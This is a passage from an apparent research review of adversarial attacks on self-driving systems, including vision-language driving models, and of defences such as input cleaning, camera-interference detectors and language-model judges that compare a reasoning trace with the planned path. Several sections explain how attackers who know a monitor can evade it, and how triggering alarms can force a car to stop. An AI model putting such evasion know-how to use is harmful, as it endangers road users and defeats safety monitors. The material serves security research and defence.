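Waymo's vice president of onboard software said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems don't meet the company's safety bar. Waymo also has a commercial reason to stress its safeguards because, as Axios points out, the standards it recommends favour a company with its head start.

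*Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (Ismail, 2026), a February article prompted by CHAI, quoted an unnamed source at a self-driving company who said that vision-language models did not yet control a production car's behaviour on their own. That fits Waymo but is less certain for Li Auto, which had by then been selling cars with a vision-language-action model (VLA) for six months, although the human driver and the emergency functions can still intervene.

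Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, told Ismail that it isn't worried about printed signs because it combines several models with safety guardrails. In the company's simplified example, the system decides whether to brake by a vote among camera, radar and lidar. Voting should work well for a pedestrian or a stopped car, which all three can detect, but it works less well for a red light, because radar and lidar can't tell which colour is lit.

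### Why an attack might not show up in the records

The attacks on language models described so far targeted research models, general-purpose models and small robots. None targeted a production car known to have a language module, so there is no documented case to analyse here. Somebody may have tried such an attack in traffic without it being recognised, because a successful attack could easily pass for an ordinary fault.

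Suppose a poster makes a car brake hard on a clear road. The incident may go unreported unless another vehicle hits the car from behind. If there is a crash report, it will probably cover the speeds, positions and damage. To identify the poster as the cause, an investigator would need the camera images, the language module's message and the planned path from that moment, and would have to rerun the same software on the same images with the poster removed. Companies rarely publish any of this, and by the time anyone investigates, the poster may be gone and an update may have replaced the software.

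Human supervision also makes attacks harder to find in accident records. If the driver takes over in time, there is no accident to record, and if the driver is too slow, the report may list driver error as the cause.

A company can find problems that the public can't. Waymo says its software automatically flags poor driving in the fleet's records, so the company would probably notice if a car repeatedly braked at the same poster. But a flag doesn't identify the cause, and engineers could correct the behaviour without suspecting an attack.

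Safety statistics don't settle the question either. Waymo reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers would have over the same distance. That makes frequent, deadly attacks very unlikely. But if attacks caused one needless stop per million miles, the fleet would have made about 200 such stops in its 200 million miles, perhaps without injuring anyone.

### Stickers on traffic signs

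Tests on production cars with no known language module give some indirect evidence. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial car's sign recognition in real driving, though a result from one car can't show how common the weakness is.

Wang, Xie and colleagues, a different group from the one behind CAD, tested four cars for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. The cars came from a list of five: Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, all from model years 2023 or 2024. The researchers agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which four they used or which result belongs to which car.

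The tests used stickers meant to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph speed-limit sign from the car. The stickers were computed with three published methods on two public detection models. Each car then drove past the signs three times at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park. An attack succeeded if the dashboard failed to show the sign when it should have. The display was right every time when the signs had no stickers.

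| Car | Sign | Sticker designs that worked |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 0 of 6 |
| C2 | Stop | 2 of 6 |
| C2 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 |
| C3 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 |
| C4 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 |

Two of 30 combinations (6.67%) worked. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% when attacks made for one research model were tested on another. Their reported rates were also poor predictors of which attack would work. The method with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while one with a reported rate of 18.9% produced a sticker that hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs.

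The average matters little to someone driving a C2, because an attacker who tried all six stop-sign stickers on that car would find two that work. Each combination was also run only three times, so a sticker that failed every time could still have a true success rate of up to about 70%.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the US in 2023. "At least" is too strong, because the estimate includes all sales of the five brands, although they tested one model from each of four.

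### Cars that remember a sign

To find out why the attacks did so badly, the researchers parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, and took the sign away. Up to a minute later, they drove past the place where it had stood. All the cars except C1 (C2, C3 and C4) still responded as if the sign were there.

A car with this kind of memory needs to recognise the sign only once, so a sticker has to hide it at every moment of the approach. A fake sign has the opposite advantage, because it has to fool the car only once. If an attack succeeds with probability *x* in each of *m* separate moments, then

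$$P(\text{hide})=x^m,\qquad P(\text{fake})=1-(1-x)^m$$

With *x* at 50% and five moments, a hiding attack works 3% of the time and a fake sign 97%.

Wang and colleagues applied a more detailed version to stickers they had printed and measured outdoors against research models. Here the attacker had full knowledge of each model:

| Method | Average success over the approach | Estimated success against a car with memory |
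|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The FTE attack hid the sign in 89% of frames within 5 metres but in only 3% between 15 and 20 metres, so an approaching car has plenty of time to recognise the sign and store it in memory before the attack becomes effective.

The estimates depend heavily on how quickly a car memorises a sign. The researchers found that one second is enough, and averaged over times from 0.05 to 1 second. With a memorisation time of one second and a speed of 30 mph, their formula gives about 70% for SIB instead of 45%. The formula also treats successive moments as independent, so it probably underestimates hiding attacks.

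By the same reasoning, the slow test drives made the attacks less likely to succeed. If a sticker works in 90% of one-second moments over the last 30 metres, a car at 5 mph has about 13 such moments and the sticker succeeds in 24% of approaches, compared with just over two moments and 79% of approaches at 30 mph.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, either. C1 resisted all six stickers despite showing no sign of memory, and the only car that any sticker fooled was C2, which has it. Differences between the cars' detectors and the public models probably matter at least as much.

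### From sign recognition to language models

The study suggests that success rates from research models can't be applied directly to products. A finished car has functions that the research model lacks, and some can block an attack. But C2 was more vulnerable than the published rates suggested, so commercial systems are not necessarily safe.

These results for sign recognisers don't establish whether attacks would work on vision-language models in production cars. A sign recogniser chooses from a short list of signs, and the stickers relied on details that may affect one detector and not another. Printed text has already worked on many vision-language models, so it may transfer to a product more easily. The tests on cars also covered only attacks that hide a real sign. A written instruction works more like a fake sign, and if a system stored a false "road closed" until the car had passed,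 one misread frame would be enough for the attack to succeed.

Memory of this kind also protects only against hiding things that stay put, such as signs, and not against hiding pedestrians.

Finally, the study measured what the dashboard showed, not whether the car braked. Researchers who rented a car with a language module might not even get useful information from the dashboard. If the car drove normally past an attack sign, they couldn't tell whether the language module had read the scene correctly or another part of the system had overruled it.

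## Tests of defences

Waymo, Li Auto and NVIDIA describe the safety checks in their cars but not how well those checks resist attacks. Researchers have tested defences on their own systems, mostly with recorded data. In August 2026, *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* still described broader defence mechanisms as "completely unevaluated for driving".

A defence can act on the camera image, the text prompt, the exchange between the language module and the planner, or the final path. A check on the path only needs to detect a bad path, so it can catch an attack from any source. A check on the image has to detect the attack itself, but it leaves more time to react.

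### How NutVLM cleans the input

Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *NutVLM*, defend both the image and the prompt. Their detector, NutNet++, divides the image into blocks, reconstructs each one and measures the error. Unfamiliar patterns are harder to reconstruct, so large errors suggest an attack. Noise over the whole image spreads the error across many blocks, while a patch concentrates it in one place. The detector measures this concentration as

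$$C=\frac{\text{error in the largest connected area}}{\text{total error}}\times(1-\tilde H)^{0.8}$$

where $\tilde H$ is close to 1 when the error is evenly spread. In an invented example, an area with 60% of the error and an $\tilde H$ of 0.5 gives a *C* of 0.34. An area with 5% of the error and an $\tilde H$ of 0.98 gives 0.002. NutNet++ flags an image if its overall error exceeds 0.2 or *C* exceeds 0.03. It treats a flagged image as patched if *C* is above 0.02, and otherwise as altered all over.

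NutVLM covers a patch with a grey mask. For an attack on the whole image, it changes the instruction instead. CLIP measures how well the image matches the prompt, and if the similarity is below 0.2, NutVLM takes CLIP's features for the prompt and moves them towards the image's features in three steps. It then finds the closest word fragments in the driving model's vocabulary and adds them to the prompt. In one example, the added text includes "remncar", "thisvideo" and three exclamation marks. Peng and colleagues intend such text to draw the model's attention back to the driving task. (Teymoorianfard and colleagues' text filter only repairs the prompt's spelling and formatting.)

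This correction has a possible weakness because it moves the prompt towards the features of the attacked image, and CAD, the main attack in the tests, uses CLIP to corrupt those features. NutVLM makes random changes to the image during the correction, which may remove some of the perturbation. If they don't, the correction could bring the prompt closer to the attacker's false story.

### NutVLM's results on Dolphins

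Peng and colleagues tested seven attacks: CAD (which they call CADA), FGSM, PGD, ZOO, AdvCLIP, AnyAttack and SGA. ZOO estimates gradients from queries, and the last three are designed to transfer between models. The table gives the same kind of overall scores as the ADvLM tests.

| Images given to Dolphins | Without NutVLM | With NutVLM |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45.03 | 46.83 |
| CAD, weakest level | 45.52 | 45.71 |
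| CAD, strongest level | 40.86 | 41.74 |
| PGD | 40.27 | 45.90 |
| AnyAttack | 43.45 | 45.31 |
| FGSM | 44.43 | 43.16 |
| ZOO | 45.74 | 47.20 |
| SGA | 46.42 | 49.87 |
| AdvCLIP | 47.44 | 49.10 |

NutVLM's clearest success was against PGD, where it returned the score to its clean level. Under FGSM, the score was worse with NutVLM than without it. Scores also rose with NutVLM under ZOO, SGA and AdvCLIP, but those attacks hadn't lowered the score, so the gains don't show that NutVLM stopped an attack.

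NutVLM raised the score by 1.8 points on clean images, more than at any level of the CAD attack. The strongest attack lowered the undefended model's score by 4.2 points and the defended model's by 5.1. NutVLM therefore improved the scores a little overall but did not reduce the damage from the attack. Under the strongest attack, NutVLM also lowered the score on traffic-light questions from 59.03 to 54.77, and those answers matter more for driving than most of the others.

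NutVLM should leave a clean image and its prompt unchanged, so its higher score on clean images suggests that its detector, NutNet++, flagged some of them by mistake, unless the difference comes from randomness in the model. NutNet++ correctly classified 71.89% of the driving images as clean, patched or altered all over, with an F1 score of 73.94%. It recognised about 86% of the attacked images in two general collections. The F1 scores for those collections match what a test without any clean images would produce, so the results there don't measure false alarms.

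The evidence for NutVLM's patch defence is stronger. Peng and colleagues placed patches on traffic signs and graded the model's answers with GPT-4o-mini. From clean images to the strongest attack, the score fell from 55.57 to 50.86 without NutVLM and from 56.07 to 53.64 with it, about half the loss. The defence helped less against the largest patches, probably because the grey mask that covers the patch also hides part of the sign.

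It is less clear that changing the prompt helps. In a comparison under CAD, the corrected prompt averaged 44.99 and a grey mask alone averaged 44.80. But that comparison lists 46.83 for the corrected prompt at the weakest attack level, while the main results list 45.71. Using 45.71 lowers the prompt's average to 44.77, slightly below the mask's. The 4.89% improvement in the paper's abstract also seems to be the sum of two separate averages, 1.06 points for whole-image attacks (including the gain on clean images) and 3.83 for patches.

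The prompt correction slowed the system from 0.46 to 0.44 frames a second, which adds about a tenth of a second per frame. The delay is small, but the model already needed more than two seconds for each frame. The tests covered only the model's answers, so they don't show whether a car would drive more safely.

### Detecting interference with the cameras

In *AD2*, a paper for the computer vision conference WACV 2026, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues measured how attacks affected driving, but tested only how well their defence detected the attacks. The two driving systems they attacked, TransFuser and InterFuser, are not vision-language models. Both combine cameras with lidar, but the attacks altered only the camera images.

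The researchers simulated three attacks in CARLA. In Poltergeist, sound disturbs a camera's image stabiliser and blurs the picture. ESIA uses electromagnetic interference to put coloured strips across the picture. SNAL adds ghost objects digitally, within a limit on how much each colour value may change. The attacker can't query the driving system or see its internals.

Each system drove one route of 1,130 metres in dense traffic. Without an attack, TransFuser's driving score was 100 and InterFuser's was 74.2. The table gives the scores when the attack altered every frame, every fourth frame and every eleventh frame.

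| Attack | TransFuser | InterFuser |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.1 / 18.0 / 36.0 | 1.5 / 26.1 / 70.0 |
| Ghost objects, weaker | 23.4 / 1.1 / 60.0 | 70.0 / 70.0 / 42.0 |
| Ghost objects, stronger | 5.4 / 21.6 / 60.0 | 50.0 / 35.0 / 42.0 |
| Interference, low | 13.0 / 13.0 / 60.0 | 70.0 / 100 / 60.0 |
| Interference, medium | 69.9 / 100 / 21.6 | 100 / 42.0 / 70.0 |
| Interference, high | 0.3 / 100 / 21.6 | 60.0 / 12.6 / 100 |

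In the worst cases, the score fell by about 99%. When every frame was blurred, TransFuser had 11 collisions, ran three red lights and got stuck after 65% of the route. This is strong evidence that bad camera images can cause a system to fail even if it also has lidar.

The smaller differences are much less reliable, because each score seems to come from a single run and the simulator's traffic varies. Under high interference, TransFuser scored 100 when the attack altered every fourth frame but 21.6 when it altered only every eleventh. Several runs per setting would show how much of that gap is due to chance.

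The detector reduces each image to 64 numbers, then uses two attention modules to check for inconsistencies. One compares images from three cameras with overlapping views, and the other compares the current frame with the previous one. The detector outputs "normal" or the name of one of the three attacks.

The detector correctly classified all 4,450 samples, 1,780 of them normal, from a route it hadn't seen in training. It took 0.16 milliseconds per sample. CyberDet, an earlier detector, classified 98.1% of samples correctly and took 0.26 milliseconds. Even with no false alarms in 1,780 normal samples, the new detector's true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.17%, which would mean one false alarm every 30 seconds at 20 frames a second.

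The perfect score also depends on training with the same three attacks. When the researchers tried to detect attacks only by how unusual the images looked, the blurred images stood out somewhat, but those with ghost objects or coloured strips overlapped with normal images. A new attack might therefore go unnoticed. A printed sign could be even harder to detect, because it is a real object that looks consistent across cameras and frames.

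### Comparing the explanation with the path

In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) tested a check on the exchange between reasoning and planning. They recorded 150 reasoning traces from Alpamayo 1.5 in AlpaSim, each with its planned path. They labelled these by hand and kept the 100 whose trace was accurate, safe and logical. In 26 of the 100, the path didn't carry out the stated manoeuvre. Seven of the model's nine unsafe paths were among these 26 mismatches.

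Their monitor gives the trace and the path to a language model, called the judge, which rates how well they match from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 or 2 raises an alarm. The judge also receives the path's position relative to the lane. Otherwise, a path that follows a right-hand bend can seem to contradict "nudge left", even if the car moves left within its lane.

The table compares four judges with two monitors that don't use the trace. One monitor raises an alarm when another road user is within about two seconds' travel. The other, SelfOracle, raises an alarm when a camera image is hard to reconstruct.

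| Monitor | Unsafe paths flagged | False alarms on safe paths | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 of 9 | 18 of 91 | Not measured |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 7 of 9 | 21 of 91 | 3.75 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7 of 9 | 32 of 91 | 30.5 s |
| Jev 1.14 | 7 of 9 | 38 of 91 | 0.10 s |
| Two-second distance | 4 of 9 | 33 of 91 | Not measured |
| SelfOracle, better version | 3 of 9 | 16 of 91 | Not measured |

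The results are promising for such a simple idea, but they rest on only nine unsafe paths. Jev, which returns probabilities instead of writing an answer, was the only judge fast enough to check nearly every plan, but it also raised the most false alarms. DeepSeek's judge takes about 3.7 seconds to check one plan, during which a car at 15 m/s travels 56 metres.

Most of Claude's false alarms came from real mismatches that happened to be harmless. With Qwen as the judge, waiting for two alarms in a row raised the share of alarms that were real mismatches from 58% to 88%, but lowered the share of mismatches caught from 88% to 60%.

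Yu and colleagues excluded 50 inaccurate traces, which came with eight more unsafe paths. A car has nobody to remove such traces beforehand. The study involved no attacks, and no alarm changed how the car drove.

(Yu and colleagues also cite VLADriveBench, which found that Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning does shape its actions. The false-trace test described earlier found no such effect in its single scene.)

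The same comparison would be much easier in Senna, where software could check the path against the fixed list of manoeuvres without a language model. But when an attack makes Senna's planner follow a false "keep speed" message, the path and the message agree. To catch that, the system would have to compare the message with something the attack hasn't affected, such as radar data or a path planned without the message.

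### Limiting what the language module can change

A design can also restrict the message in advance. In *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026), vision-language models can influence only the car's speed, while a fixed image-processing program controls collision avoidance and sideways clearance. Two models each vote twice on whether there is a hazard, once using the original image and once using its mirror image. The system can abstain if the votes split two-two. Mirroring might help against printed text, since reversed words are harder to read. The paper tests this arrangement only offline, on 272 frames, so the votes did not control a car.

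This is close to a planner that accepts only more cautious advice, but a model with control over speed might still be able to recommend going faster. *Vision and Language* (2026) recommends a stricter role for the language model, as a conservative "screening layer" that flags possible risks but cannot serve as a detector on its own.

In *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the language module sets safety limits instead of recommending manoeuvres. Every two seconds, it labels the road surface, weather, time of day and lighting from fixed lists. Software uses the labels to estimate tyre grip and visibility, and these estimates limit how the controller may steer, accelerate and brake. The controller runs 20 times a second and doesn't wait for new labels. In the CARLA simulator, the system completed every trial across a range of weather, road surfaces and lighting, and did better than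 a conventional controller.

An attacker who can change only these labels can't command a turn into a barrier, but a false label can loosen the limits. With invented grip values of 0.8 for dry asphalt and 0.2 for snow, a car at 15 m/s needs 14 metres to stop on the dry road and 57 on the snow. Labelling snow as dry could make the car follow far too closely. Allowing labels only to tighten the limits wouldn't solve this. If the default limits suited a dry road, hiding the snow would still leave the car going too fast, and if they suited snow, the car would drive very slowly everywhere.

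### Rejecting an unsafe path

According to *Commit2Drive* (2026), guaranteed limits on driving VLAs come mainly from rule-based software outside the model. The GPS rule that blocked Wong and colleagues' steering patches is one example.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a monitor that predicts the result of each command over the next few steps. If the predicted result is unsafe or would make the trip impossible to finish, the monitor rejects the command, and a backup controller keeps the car in its lane and slows it down. The current version supervises a rule-based planner, so it hasn't yet handled a language model's mistakes.

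*Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a vision-language model as the monitor and gives it the front camera image with the planned path drawn on it. The designer chooses the highest acceptable rate of missed unsafe paths, and the method adjusts the monitor to stay below it. A monitor could meet this limit by rejecting every path, so its false alarms matter just as much. Such guarantees normally assume that new cases resemble the ones used for the adjustment, and an attacker deliberately breaks that assumption. An altered camera image could also mislead the monitor and the planner together. Bench2ADVLM's switch between adapters has a similar weakness.

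### Attackers who know the defence

None of the tests of NutVLM, AD² or Yu and colleagues' monitor included an attack designed to get past the defence. Peng and colleagues call CAD "adaptive", but its designers adapted it to driving models, not to NutVLM, which was published about a year later. An attacker who knew NutVLM's rules could try to make a patch's error look evenly spread, so that the system would change the prompt instead of covering the patch.

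Sahu and colleagues state that their attacker doesn't know about the detector. They argue that adapting to it would require sound or electromagnetic patterns too precise to be practical. This argument may hold for the blur and the interference, but it doesn't apply to the ghost objects, which the attacker adds digitally.

In *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026) tested their check for signs that a robot's written plan no longer fits its instruction. They used simulated robot arms, so the figures don't carry over to cars. The check's score is the probability that it rates a random attacked case as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It scored 0.996 against a simple attack on the text, but 0.493 once the attacker took the check into account. The adapted attack did as much damage to the task as the simple one.

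The check largely missed attacks on the robot's camera, even when they weren't adapted to evade it, with scores of at most 0.69. The altered image affects both the plan and the action, so the two can still agree. A driving model's explanation and path can agree for the same reason.

Trinh and colleagues also combined this check with one for unusual movements. Under a camera attack, the robot succeeded in 49.8% of runs without the combined guard and 42.2% with it. The guard also lowered the success rate on clean runs by about eight percentage points. But their scoring counts every run with an alarm as a failure, so the guard couldn't have raised the success rate. For a car, the scoring would have to count a stop before a collision as a success.

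### When the attacker wants the car to stop

If a defence stops the car after every alarm, an attacker can stop the car by setting off the alarm, which is easier than misleading the driving system. With a detector like AD²'s, any blur strong enough to trigger it would stop the car. Sahu and colleagues suggest switching to a safe mode, such as parking, but leave this for future work.

In these tests, a stopped car and a dangerous one received almost the same driving score. Under the strongest continuous interference, TransFuser covered about three metres with no recorded infractions and scored 0.26, compared with 0.13 in the run with 11 collisions.

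Sahu and colleagues credit InterFuser's safety controller with limiting the damage from the attacks, but the two systems they compared differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the controller's effect. The controller's caution also made InterFuser drive slowly and stop unnecessarily even without an attack, and on clean images it ran out of time after 74% of the route.

False alarms become a bigger problem when real danger is rare. If *p* is the share of unsafe paths, *r* the share of them that a monitor flags and *f* its false-alarm rate on safe paths, then

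$$P(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{p\,r}{p\,r+(1-p)\,f}$$

In Yu and colleagues' test with Claude as the judge, 28% of the alarms were for unsafe paths. But 9% of all the paths in the test were unsafe, far more than a usable car would plan. If only one path in a thousand were unsafe, and the monitor still flagged safe and unsafe paths at the same rates, about one alarm in 250 would be for an unsafe path. Stopping at every alarm would then make sense only if avoiding one unsafe path were worth roughly 250 needless stops, and a hard stop in fast traffic can itself cause a crash.

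The response can instead depend on how strong the evidence is. Yu and colleagues found that when only the lowest rating raised an alarm, 77% to 88% of the alarms were real mismatches, but the monitor caught only 27% to 42% of all mismatches. They suggest a strict setting for disruptive responses such as a fallback manoeuvre, and a looser one for recording plans for engineers to review later. The right setting may also vary with the scene, as Priyadershi and Frtunikj argue for noise limits on Alpamayo R1.

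The fallback also needs checking. In *AutoAgent0* (2026), the system verifies a recovery path before the car follows it, and a new hazard can interrupt the manoeuvre. If no path passes, the car brakes cautiously, but with less assurance than a verified path provides. A dual-system design could respond more mildly by ignoring the language module for a while and letting the planner continue at a lower speed. However, an attacker could use this response to shut the module out, as with a time limit on its answers.
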